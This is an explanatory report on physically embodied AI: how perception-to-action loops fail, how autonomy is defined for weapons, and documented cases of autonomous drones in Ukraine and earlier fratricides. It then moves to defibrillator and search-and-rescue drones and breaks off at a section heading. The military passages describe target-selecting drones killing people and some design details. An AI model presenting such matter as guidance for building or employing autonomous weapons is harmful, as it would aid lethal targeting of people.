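# Physically embodied AI in combat and civilian emergencies

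## What are these machines, and how do they differ from other AI?

Embodied AI means machines that sense the physical world and act on it, using software at least partly trained on data. Examples include driverless taxis, walking robots, delivery drones and some of the armed drones now flying over Ukraine. A chatbot doesn't qualify because it has no sensors or motors, and a welding arm that repeats a fixed path doesn't because nothing in it comes from training. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, a study of risks and policy, place these machines where classical robots overlap with software agents, and concede that the term is partly a marketing device. The boundary is especially unclear for weapons. Cummings (2026), an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot who studies driverless-car crashes, reports in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* that most of the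 AI in weapons still consists of hand-written rules, though militaries are working hard to add learned parts.

### The control loop

These machines all run some version of the same loop of sensing, recognising, planning and acting. A camera, radar or laser scanner takes a measurement. Recognition software turns the measurement into a description, such as a truck ahead and a kerb to the right. A planner picks a path that suits the description and the goal, and a controller converts the path into commands for motors or fins. The machine moves, which slightly changes what its sensors measure, and the loop starts again.

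Each step uses the previous step's output without checking it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how misclassifying an object in the first steps leads to flawed reasoning, an unsafe plan and a dangerous movement. Because the machine repeats these steps, a later frame may correct the error, unless the machine has already done something irreversible.

Engineers can use machine learning for one step of the loop or nearly all of it. At the low end, they train only an object detector, a neural network that learns from labelled pictures to draw boxes around certain kinds of object, and write the planner and controller by hand. They can instead train a control policy, which takes readings such as joint angles and speed and outputs motor commands. A walking robot may use a control policy to place its feet while other software picks the route.

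The most ambitious arrangement is the vision-language-action model, which maps images and a written instruction to movement. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write such a model as π(Aₜ | oₜ). Here oₜ is the model's input at time t, which consists of camera images, the instruction and, in robots that handle objects, readings from the robot's own body. Aₜ is a "chunk" of the next H movements, and π is the trained network, usually with 3 to 7 billion adjustable numbers. Some designs first produce an intermediate step that people can read, such as a subtask in words or a path drawn on the image. Others go directly from pixels to movement, so an engineer tracing an error has no list of recognised objects to inspect.

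Chunks exist because large models are slow. RT-2, the 2023 model that gave the class its name, ran at one to three cycles a second. The later π₀ computes a chunk in 73 milliseconds and can send up to 50 commands a second, but the robot relies on an older image while it carries out each chunk. Most of these models also keep no record of earlier moments. Their size limits where they can run, which matters a good deal in a blackout or under radio jamming. Kadam and Parsa found that wherever developers name their hardware, the main model runs on a desktop or data-centre processor or in the cloud, and small on-board computers are used only for the robot's half of a split system.

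### One cycle in a small drone

Suppose, using round figures, that a quadcopter is following a truck at 20 metres a second. Its camera takes 30 frames a second, each 640 pixels wide and covering 60 degrees. The drone travels two-thirds of a metre between frames. Glare, dust or vibration can spoil a frame before any software processes it. The image of the truck also loses detail with distance. A truck 2.5 metres wide spans about 14 pixels at 100 metres and 7 at 200.

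The detector then outputs a box, the label "truck" and a confidence score, say 0.83. These scores are often unreliable as probabilities. A score of 0.83 means that 83 in 100 such boxes contain trucks only if somebody has checked the scores against labelled pictures from similar scenes. The detector can also use only the labels it learned, so if "ambulance" was not among them, it labels an ambulance as a truck or doesn't detect it.

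The software then discards every box that scores below a threshold the engineers have set, such as 0.6. Raising the threshold filters out more false detections but also more real trucks, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A drone searching a flood for survivors should use a low threshold, because a false alarm wastes a minute and a miss may leave someone to die. On an attack drone, a false alarm can kill a stranger, which is a reason to set the threshold higher.

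At 30 frames per second, a detector that produces one false detection in every 1,000 frames produces one about every 33 seconds. Requiring five detections in a row would nearly eliminate these errors if they were independent, but successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a shadow mistaken for a truck in one will probably be mistaken for a truck in the next.

The tracker predicts where the box should appear in the next frame and matches it to the nearest detection. When two similar trucks cross paths, it can switch from one to the other. If a person approved the first truck as a target, the drone is then following a truck that nobody approved, and the screen may not show the switch.

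In the last step, the controller steers the drone. The centre of the box is 80 pixels to the right of the image centre, or about 8 degrees with this lens, so the controller orders a proportional turn. If the motors respond a tenth of a second after the exposure, the drone has by then flown 2 metres and a truck crossing at 15 metres a second has moved 1.5. The controller therefore has to aim at where it predicts the truck will be, and that prediction is wrong if the truck brakes.

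There are no public figures on which step fails most often in weapons. For driverless cars, Cummings sorted crashes in California in 2023 by the step that failed. Possible false detections, in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there and is hit from behind, accounted for 50%. Unexpected actions by other people made up 33%, missed detections 10% and bad plans 7%. The 50% figure is the least certain because it is based on how often other vehicles hit these cars from behind (about 30% of crashes between human drivers are of that kind). A car that braked for a good reason, but more sharply than the driver behind expected, would be counted in the same group. It may be more important that developers had anticipated only the two rarer kinds of crash and that the two more common kinds were discovered on public roads.

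### Autonomy belongs to a function

The quadcopter could be autonomous in flying or in choosing a target without being autonomous in both. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank, lists weapon functions that can each be autonomous: acquiring, tracking and identifying targets, pointing them out to an operator, ranking them, timing the shot, and steering the weapon over the last stretch (terminal guidance). Calling a whole machine "autonomous" doesn't specify which of these functions it performs on its own. "Unmanned" is even less informative, since a typical strike by one small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank.

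SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineers' association, grades driving automation on six levels by how much of the driving the system does, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (all of it, everywhere). At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over within the conditions the system's makers have set. One car can have a Level 4 feature for a city centre and a Level 2 feature for the motorway.

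The terms for weapons are cruder and describe a person's role in choosing and attacking targets. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each action. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts on its own while a person watches and can veto. With a human "out of the loop", nobody is involved after launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the US military's policy, Directive 3000.09, bases its categories on the person's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

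The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons with a person "on the loop", meaning an operator who can override them. In American usage, "in the loop" covers fire-and-forget missiles, whose operator picks the target and may have no say after that. It also covers weapons sent against a "specific target group". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article in an online law and policy journal, tests that phrase with a swarm of drones launched at a particular formation of tanks, which scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the original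 approval still covers each tank, wherever it has gone.

A weapon can also change category without a change in hardware. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator has to make the final decision on every attack. The person is in the loop by choice, so a commander could decide to let the drone attack without waiting for that decision.

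### Operating conditions, fallback and remote help

Engineers design and test a machine for certain places, weather, speeds and situations, which together are called its operational design domain. Global rules for automated driving, which a UN forum approved in 2026, require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The requirement applies within that domain, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security firm AUTOCRYPT. An emergency can take a machine outside its domain even if the machine stays where it is. For example, a street that suited a robotaxi may have fire hoses across it an hour later.

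A machine's fallback behaviour is what it does when it cannot carry on. A car may stop or pull over, and a drone may hover, land or fly home while its battery lasts. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft loses its radio link, the 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's weapons directive prohibits it from picking targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area to break it off or request input from its operator.

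Driverless cars also usually turn to a person for help. In remote assistance, someone at a distance answers a query from the car or tells it how to proceed, usually without steering. In remote driving, that person drives the car. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) gives examples in which a driverless vehicle that depends on a remote driver is rated Level 3 and one that receives only remote assistance is rated Level 4.

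Cummings argues that no true self-driving car exists, because every company relies on remote staff, and that any claim that AI drives better than people is therefore false. She is right that the staff are part of the system, and that the cars' record is not evidence of how well a weapon would perform if it moves too fast for such help. But crash data can still show whether cars and staff together crash less often than ordinary drivers, whether or not the cars count as self-driving.

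### What changes when software acts

A physical machine's wrong movement does damage directly, whereas a chatbot's wrong paragraph does damage only when somebody believes it or acts on it. Perlo and colleagues stress that the physical consequences can be immediate and irreversible. Supervisors also have little time to step in, since a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 14 metres in the second it might take them to notice a problem. The people in its way have usually not agreed to the risk, and pedestrians lack the training and fencing that protect a factory worker beside a robot.

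When a company installs the same model in thousands of vehicles, the same situation will tend to cause the same error in all of them, whereas a thousand human drivers would make different errors. Cummings notes that Waymo, the robotaxi company, had to recall all its self-driving vehicles because they kept driving around stopped school buses. A correction can also reach the whole fleet. In war, a disguise that fools one drone will probably fool every drone running that version of the software.

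Target-recommendation systems fall on the other side of this line as long as a person reads the recommendation and decides. That person may defer too readily to the system, which psychologists call automation bias, but can still refuse. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover both the munition and the software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once, because it thinks the decision to strike is increasingly made in that software. The argument is strong where the software's output goes straight to the drones, because the software and drones then form one machine with its parts in different places. But the proposal would blur a useful distinction where an officer still has to give the order.

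### Why combat and emergencies belong together, and where they part

Fires, floods and battles strain the control loop in much the same ways. Smoke, rubble and people running in unexpected directions produce images unlike those in the training data, which engineers call distribution shift. Radio links fail when a storm brings down the masts or an enemy jams the signal, and CSIS calls dependence on these links the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. People in danger are near the machine and may be unable to move away.

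The International Committee of the Red Cross drew on civilian experience for this reason. In a paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, ICRC (2019) argued that the consequences of using such weapons become harder to predict as the surroundings or the task grow more complex, or as the machine is allowed to operate for longer or over a wider area. Cummings adds that civilian evidence is also useful for a practical reason, because American driverless-car companies have to report their crashes while armies do not publish their failures. The kinds of failure carry over to combat, but nobody can calculate combat error rates from civilian crash figures.

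An enemy can study a combat drone and adapt to it, whereas a fire cannot. He may recover a crashed drone, learn what its detector responds to and repaint his trucks, after which earlier test results no longer hold. Directive 3000.09 therefore calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries", as the Congressional Research Service notes. Civilian machines can be attacked too, though a taxi company faces this far less routinely than an army does. Li and colleagues cite small alterations to a visual input that can make a car misread a stop sign.

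The deeper difference is that a weapon is meant to harm someone. When a self-driving taxi or a rescue robot injures a person, something has gone wrong, and stopping the machine is usually safer. A weapon injures people even when it works as designed, so its errors lie in hitting the wrong target. Its records may not reveal those errors, because a lawful strike and a mistaken one can both be logged as a detection, a steady track and an impact. Users of an autonomous weapon do not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of a strike (ICRC, 2026). Commanders therefore have to judge beforehand whether every strike it could make, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active, would be lawful.

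## What have autonomous weapons done in combat so far?

Armies in Ukraine are letting software take over parts of an attack mainly because the radio link between pilot and drone keeps failing. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers protect a valuable vehicle or position out to 200 or 300 metres, so the pilot loses contact with the drone during its final approach. Larger jammers with their own generators disrupt radio over much wider areas. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces says that Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too. Hills and buildings also block signals, even without jamming.

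Good pilots are also scarce. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually a quadcopter, that a pilot steers by watching its camera feed. The pilot must constantly control pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand. The signal can lag by two to three seconds, in which time a truck at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that pilots have become prime targets. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, whereas manual flying takes many hours of practice. This matters to Ukraine, which has far fewer soldiers than Russia and wants to take as many as possible out of direct combat.

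Defenders have very little time to respond to incoming drones. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, envisages sentry drones, placed in front of a trench, that would watch the sky, take off by themselves and ram an attacker. Small Wars Journal (2026), an online military journal, describes a 64-drone interceptor battery, still in development, that needs a person only at the last step.

As an alternative to autonomy, both armies fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which jammers can't affect. But the cable adds weight, reduces the drone's explosive payload and limits its flight time, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

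### Terminal guidance and its hit rates

Terminal guidance is the most common use of AI in attack drones. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, the pilot enters a PIN before the mission so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use the targeting function. The pilot then flies to the area by video. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is past the jamming. Once the pilot sees a target and locks on to it, the software steers the final descent. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the drone's course towards thinner armour. The Fourth Law sells a comparable module, with camera and computer, for about $50 to $100.

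Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, uses simple tracking software. After the operator locks on to a target, the software follows a moving patch of strong contrast without identifying what it is. CSIS says this simplicity makes the system robust and cheap to run. It also means that if the tracking drifts from an armoured vehicle to a passing bus, the software cannot detect that the type of target has changed.

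The best available hit rates come from the Ukrainian interviews. Frontline operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually reach only 30 to 50%. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed that autonomous navigation raises success rates from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. With it, units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

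These estimates come from people who use or sell the equipment, and no published log of launches and hits supports them. They are roughly consistent with one another. At a 12% success rate, an army needs about eight drones per hit on average, and at 75% it needs 1.3. The size of the improvement is less clear. CSIS puts it at three to four times, which fits only if the comparison is with the top of the unguided range, since going from 15% to 75% would be a fivefold gain. For a skilled pilot, the success rate would come closer to doubling.

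The hit rates also depend on what the interviewees counted. If they counted guided attacks only from the moment of lock-on, they left out drones that jammers or gunfire had stopped earlier, while the figure for manual flying probably includes those losses. The term "hit" is loose too, because operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable" radius, which may disable a tank without destroying it. Hit rates also don't measure how often the pilot picked the wrong target.

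*Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, mentions success rates "as high as 95%" for drones that intercept other drones with AI assistance. This figure deserves less weight because it appears in a photo caption without a source and is a maximum rather than an average.

Terminal guidance has spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. By January 2026 the New York Times was describing growing use of drones that finish an attack without a person, according to *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Belarusian news site Charter 97. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister for six months until the summer of 2026, told Resilience Media that the ministry ultimately wanted machine vision and AI on "100%" of frontline drones. CSIS reports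 that every mass-produced Russian Molniya drone has basic AI functions, and that Russian forces launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025.

In all these attacks, a person is supposed to have seen and chosen the target. There are far fewer reported cases in which software chose the target, or in which a crew fired based on the software's label.

### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

The best-documented deaths came long before machine-learning software reached the battlefield. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The computer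 used hand-written rules about flight path and speed, which the inquiry judged too broad for the missiles Iraq might have had. The battery also queried the jet's identification transponder and received no reply. Its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through another battery because their own communications equipment was still in transit.

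On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The Patriot system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it then fired without a separate order. The people involved apparently did not realise that making the launchers ready would cause the battery to fire. People were also involved in the first shootdown, where they acted on a false label.

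The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. With so many friendly flights for each missile, even a very low rate of misclassification made it likely that a Patriot would eventually hit a friendly aircraft. The same problem arises when a drone searches for a few military trucks on roads full of civilian ones.

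The evidence is strong because the people killed were allies. The coalition had access to the wreckage, the data and the crews, and the victims' governments had every reason to investigate. None of the later cases below has had a similar inquiry.

### A Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020

In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported on fighting the year before, when the Tripoli government's forces pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel listed the Kargu-2, an armed quadcopter from the Turkish company STM, among the weapons that "hunted down" Haftar's convoys. It called the drone a lethal autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link to its operator. Many journalists took this to be the first time a machine had killed someone without a human deciding to.

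An autonomous Kargu-2 attack in Libya is possible, but the public evidence does not establish one. The panel did not describe a particular Kargu-2 strike or identify anyone the drone had killed, and its sentence about the Kargu-2 also covered drones that people fly by remote control. The panel said the weapon had been set up to attack without a data link, but it offered no recording or log showing that any attack happened that way. STM's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Wreckage can show that a Kargu-2 was in Libya, but a drone that a person steered into a truck leaves much the same debris as one that found the truck itself.

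### Ten drones near Bakhmut, 2024

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that Ukraine had deliberately sent ten quadcopters to the front in an autonomous mode he called "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) summarises the interview, given at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said the drones searched for and attacked targets with no video feed or connection to a pilot. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators later flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

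Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says the test took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. According to UNITED24 Media, Kokhanovskyy's statements are still the only evidence that a weapon of this kind has killed soldiers.

He was in a position to know, and he volunteered information that was awkward for his government, whose rules require a person to verify the target. But he also makes drones and has a reason to advertise what they can do. The result was inferred, and some of the damage may have had another cause, since artillery, mines and piloted drones were killing soldiers and destroying trucks in the same area. The ten drones seem to have made about three hits at most. The others may have missed, crashed or found nothing, and there is no video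 to show which.

If his description is accurate, the main protection for civilians was the choice of where to send the drones. That may be tolerable in a ruined town that its residents have left, but would be reckless almost anywhere else. The reports describe the test as a one-off. One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred from the episode that keeping people in the loop must have proved more effective militarily, but Ukraine's own ban would explain the lack of further tests equally well.

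### Russia's V2U, 2025

There is more physical evidence for the V2U, a Russian attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in the V2Us they recovered in June and July 2025, so operators could have had some contact with them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. According to CSIS, the drone carries a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia makes for robots, and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available object detector. It navigates with a camera and a laser altimeter instead of satellite signals. CSIS concludes from this evidence that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

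The missing modem is good evidence that nobody could control the later drones in flight. The evidence for what V2Us have done in combat is weaker. In the most striking report, from May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as target selection by the group, but a person may have redirected the drones over the mobile network. V2Us recovered only weeks later still had modems, and the first ones without modems were found about five months after the attack.

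CSIS also suggests that V2Us recognise one another by markings on their wings, which would let them fly as a group in radio silence. CSIS describes this as an inference from images and observed behaviour.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike, 6 July 2026

The fullest account of a killing by an autonomous weapon concerns a Molniya drone that exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Russian operators had programmed it before launch to fly to that station. It could stay on course by comparing the view from its camera with stored images of the terrain. The Ukrainian officials and drone experts whom Kramer interviewed said that the drone chose its exact target by itself when it was near the station. They think it was aiming for propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise.

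The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded before reaching its targets. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

A crash like this can happen if software misses the wall, plans a bad path or turns the aircraft too late. The drone may therefore have recognised the tanks correctly and still killed three people who were not its target. Better recognition would not have saved them. Nor would success have made the attack safe, since its aim was to blow up gas tanks at a civilian petrol station. (Whether that was lawful, and who should answer for it, are separate questions.)

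Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an exiled Russian news outlet's summary of the Times investigation, lists several findings that led the Ukrainians to conclude that no pilot was involved. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. The Russians had not encrypted the computers' contents, so the investigators could examine stored terrain images and code that showed which kinds of target the drones had learned to attack.

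The code is the most important of these findings because only it shows that the drone was looking for a kind of object, but so far the public has only the Ukrainian officials' description of it. The lack of antennas and signals rules out radio control, but a fibre-optic drone would also lack both, and older drones that fly to preset coordinates don't need a pilot either. The Jetson computer shows that the drone could have run a neural network, but it doesn't show what the software was doing, and Russia puts the same module in other weapons.

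Independent confirmation is limited to the hardware. Ukrainian officials showed Times reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. As a party to the war, Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Many other outlets covered the story, including Semafor in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), but they relayed the Times's findings and added no evidence.

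Still, this is the strongest public case so far in which learned software chose what to strike and people died as a result. The evidence includes named victims, a date, a place, recovered hardware and a specific account of how the weapon worked. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at CSIS, told the Times that it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. CSIS had earlier referred to civilian casualties from the V2U, but "casualties" includes the injured.

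People disagree about how much the drone decided. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool" that had been trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. Arguably, the operator chose the station as the target and the software chose only the point of impact, much as terminal guidance does. But a pilot who uses terminal guidance sees the target through the drone's camera shortly before the strike and can notice a young woman standing next to it, whereas this drone's operator made their last decision before launch.

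### Trials on both sides

The July strike was one of a series. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in waves over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukrainian investigators had found a similar drone, with a camera and a computer but no antenna, before the fatal attack. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that the drones target fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. Nobody outside Russia seems to know why, but fuel pumps and propane tanks have distinctive shapes and stay in one place, which would make them convenient for a test.

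On 12 August, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, contained a Jetson Orin module. According to The Insider, the module dated from March 2025, well after Western countries had restricted such exports to Russia. As with the drones, the module alone does not show whether the missile picks its own targets.

Ukraine is also testing autonomous weapons. In an interview at the end of July, Fedorov, who was recently defence minister, described a drone that chooses targets autonomously, with no radio connection to a pilot (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but had not put it into mass production. Fedorov is a better source than a manufacturer, but he is also Ukraine's best-known advocate of robotic warfare. By late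 August there were no reports of deaths from these strikes.

His account seems to conflict with Ukraine's rules. According to UNITED24 Media, the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stage. The outlet also writes that the country has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. The rules may allow experiments, or the tests may have gone ahead despite them. Officials at Kokhanovskyy's press event said the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rules, Tom's Hardware reports.

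Two companies plan to make drones more autonomous. ZIR System sells a module about the size of a bar of soap that detects targets from a kilometre away and can steer a drone to them without a radio link. Its software can label infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans. The company wants to build a version that flies, finds targets and attacks them on its own. The Fourth Law has a five-stage plan that began with terminal guidance. The later stages are dropping bombs and flying home, recognising targets automatically, navigating without GPS, and taking off and landing without a pilot. After the final stage, a soldier would only launch the drone and mark a point on a map.

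Some Ukrainian drones already coordinate with one another. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, citing a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, describes three that flew towards a Russian position at night and decided together when to strike. Letting software decide when to strike is a smaller step than letting it choose whom to attack.

### Why the record is so thin

The obvious reason is secrecy, since an army that admits to using such weapons gives the enemy useful information and risks legal and political trouble. The Bakhmut test became public only after about two years. CSIS conducted dozens of interviews for its study of Ukraine, which describes events as late as December 2024, and concluded that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. If Kokhanovskyy is right, the test had already happened, and the interviewees either did not know about it or did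 not disclose it.

Autonomous weapons also leave less evidence than piloted ones. A piloted drone sends back video, which its unit can save and often ends up online. Small Wars Journal observes that a drone without a data link may leave no footage or operator's log, and a successful attack destroys the onboard computer. Investigators therefore learn mostly from drones that failed to explode, which may not be typical. They also need to be able to read the software. Ukrainian companies encrypt theirs, and if Russia starts to do the same, investigators in another case like Zaporizhzhia may learn little beyond what the circuit board shows.

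The public record also tends to be skewed toward Russian autonomy over Ukrainian autonomy because of where the wreckage falls. Russian drones land in Ukrainian cities, where officials can collect the parts and show them to foreign reporters. Ukraine's test strikes hit occupied Crimea, which is largely closed to independent journalists.

Manufacturers exaggerate as well. Kronshtadt, a Russian drone company, has promoted plans for AI-controlled swarms since 2021, yet CSIS found no evidence that anyone has used them in combat. ZALA Aero, another Russian maker, reported that its Lancet drones had hit fast-moving Ukrainian naval drones, and some took this as a sign of greater autonomy. Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage thought the flight path looked like a human pilot's. A Lancet operator has described switching on an AI feature for the final approach, so the weapon probably has terminal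 guidance. That does not show whether a human or the AI was steering in the video.

Finally, people disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Many Ukrainians use "autonomous" for any unmanned system. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people controlled all of the machines remotely. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations argues in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) that even an anti-personnel mine is an autonomous weapon, because it explodes when someone steps on it. By her definition, autonomous weapons have been killing people for well over a century. If the term covers only learned software that picks its own target without any link to a person, the claimed deaths in public reports are the disputed ones in Libya, "a couple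 of soldiers" near Bakhmut and three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

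## What happens when autonomous machines meet civilian emergencies?

People send some of these machines to emergencies on purpose, and of these, drones that carry defibrillators have the best published record. An automated external defibrillator (AED), which bystanders can use without training, reads the heart's rhythm and gives a shock if that might restore a normal beat. The chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by up to a tenth with every minute before the shock, and the nearest AED is often locked in an office or a gym.

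### Defibrillators by air

In the summer of 2020, Schierbeck and colleagues stationed drones carrying automated external defibrillators (AEDs) in Gothenburg, Sweden, and sent them to suspected cardiac arrests alongside the usual ambulances (*Automated external defibrillators delivered by drones to patients with suspected out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, 2022). Of 14 eligible calls, drones took off for 12 and delivered the AED on 11, usually within about 9 metres of the intended spot. They arrived before the ambulance in 64% of cases, with a median lead of 1 minute 52 seconds.

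The same group then ran five drones in western Sweden from April 2021 to May 2022, covering about 200,000 people. *Drone delivery of automated external defibrillators compared with ambulance arrival* (2023) reports that drones flew to 72 of 211 alerts and delivered an AED in 58 of those. In the 55 cases where the researchers could compare arrival times, the drone arrived before the ambulance in 37, by a median of 3 minutes 14 seconds.

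Only 18 of those 37 patients turned out to have had a cardiac arrest. Bystanders attached the drone's AED to six of them before the ambulance came, two received a shock, and one was alive 30 days later. The evidence that the drone saved time is solid, because the drone and ambulance were sent to the same calls. The effect on survival is unknown, since the one survivor might have lived without the drone. The weak point seems to be getting the AED to the patient, because a bystander who is alone has to stop chest compressions to fetch it from outside.

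A dispatch centre raised the alarm, and software flew the drone along a planned route, out of sight of a remote pilot who supervised and could step in. The drone then hovered and lowered the AED on a winch. In the terms used for weapons, people were in the loop for choosing the destination and on the loop during the flight. The system worked in large part because the drone needed only an address and a clear patch of ground, and did not have to recognise or diagnose a patient.

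### Police calls, searches and fires

Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018. A drone takes off from a roof, a pilot at a desk flies it to the address, and officers watch the video on their way there. Newer drones can launch from a charging dock, avoid obstacles and fly home by themselves. But a person still makes the judgements that lives depend on, such as whether a man in the video is holding a gun or a phone.

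With search drones, people leave more of the searching to the machine. Leaves can hide people from a thermal camera, and *An autonomous drone for search and rescue in forests using airborne optical sectioning* (Schedl and colleagues, 2021) describes a way around this. The drone merged many thermal images from different points on its path, as if it had taken them through one very wide lens. This blurred the leaves but kept a warm body on the ground sharp, and a trained network then searched the merged picture for people. In 17 field tests, the drone found 38 of 42 hidden people: 30 of 34 on fixed routes, and all eight when it could change course to check uncertain sightings.

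Finding eight out of eight doesn't prove that the drone is reliable, because a system that finds people only three times in four would get the same result about one time in ten. The volunteers also weren't injured, half buried or cold from a night outdoors, all conditions that would make a person harder to see in a thermal image. Searchers therefore shouldn't rule out an area just because the drone found no one there.

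Robots that fight fires in buildings mostly have little or no autonomy. When Notre-Dame burned in 2019, the Paris fire brigade drove a tracked robot called Colossus into the cathedral by remote control and used its water cannon where the roof might fall on a crew. This kept firefighters at a distance and didn't require machine learning.

Wildfire projects are more ambitious because a fire is easiest to put out in its first minutes, often before a crew can reach it. In a 2024 demonstration, the aircraft maker Sikorsky and a start-up called Rain had a software-controlled Black Hawk helicopter find a small test fire and drop water on it. XPRIZE Wildfire, a prize contest, set competitors the harder task of finding and suppressing a fire somewhere in 1,000 square kilometres within ten minutes, while ignoring decoys. A real wildfire adds smoke, violent wind and other low-flying aircraft. In January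 2025, a drone flown by a hobbyist hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and put the plane out of service.

If a drone carrying a defibrillator can't take off, the ambulance is still on its way. A driverless taxi, however, isn't sent to the emergency and can make it worse just by being there.

### Four ways to get in the way

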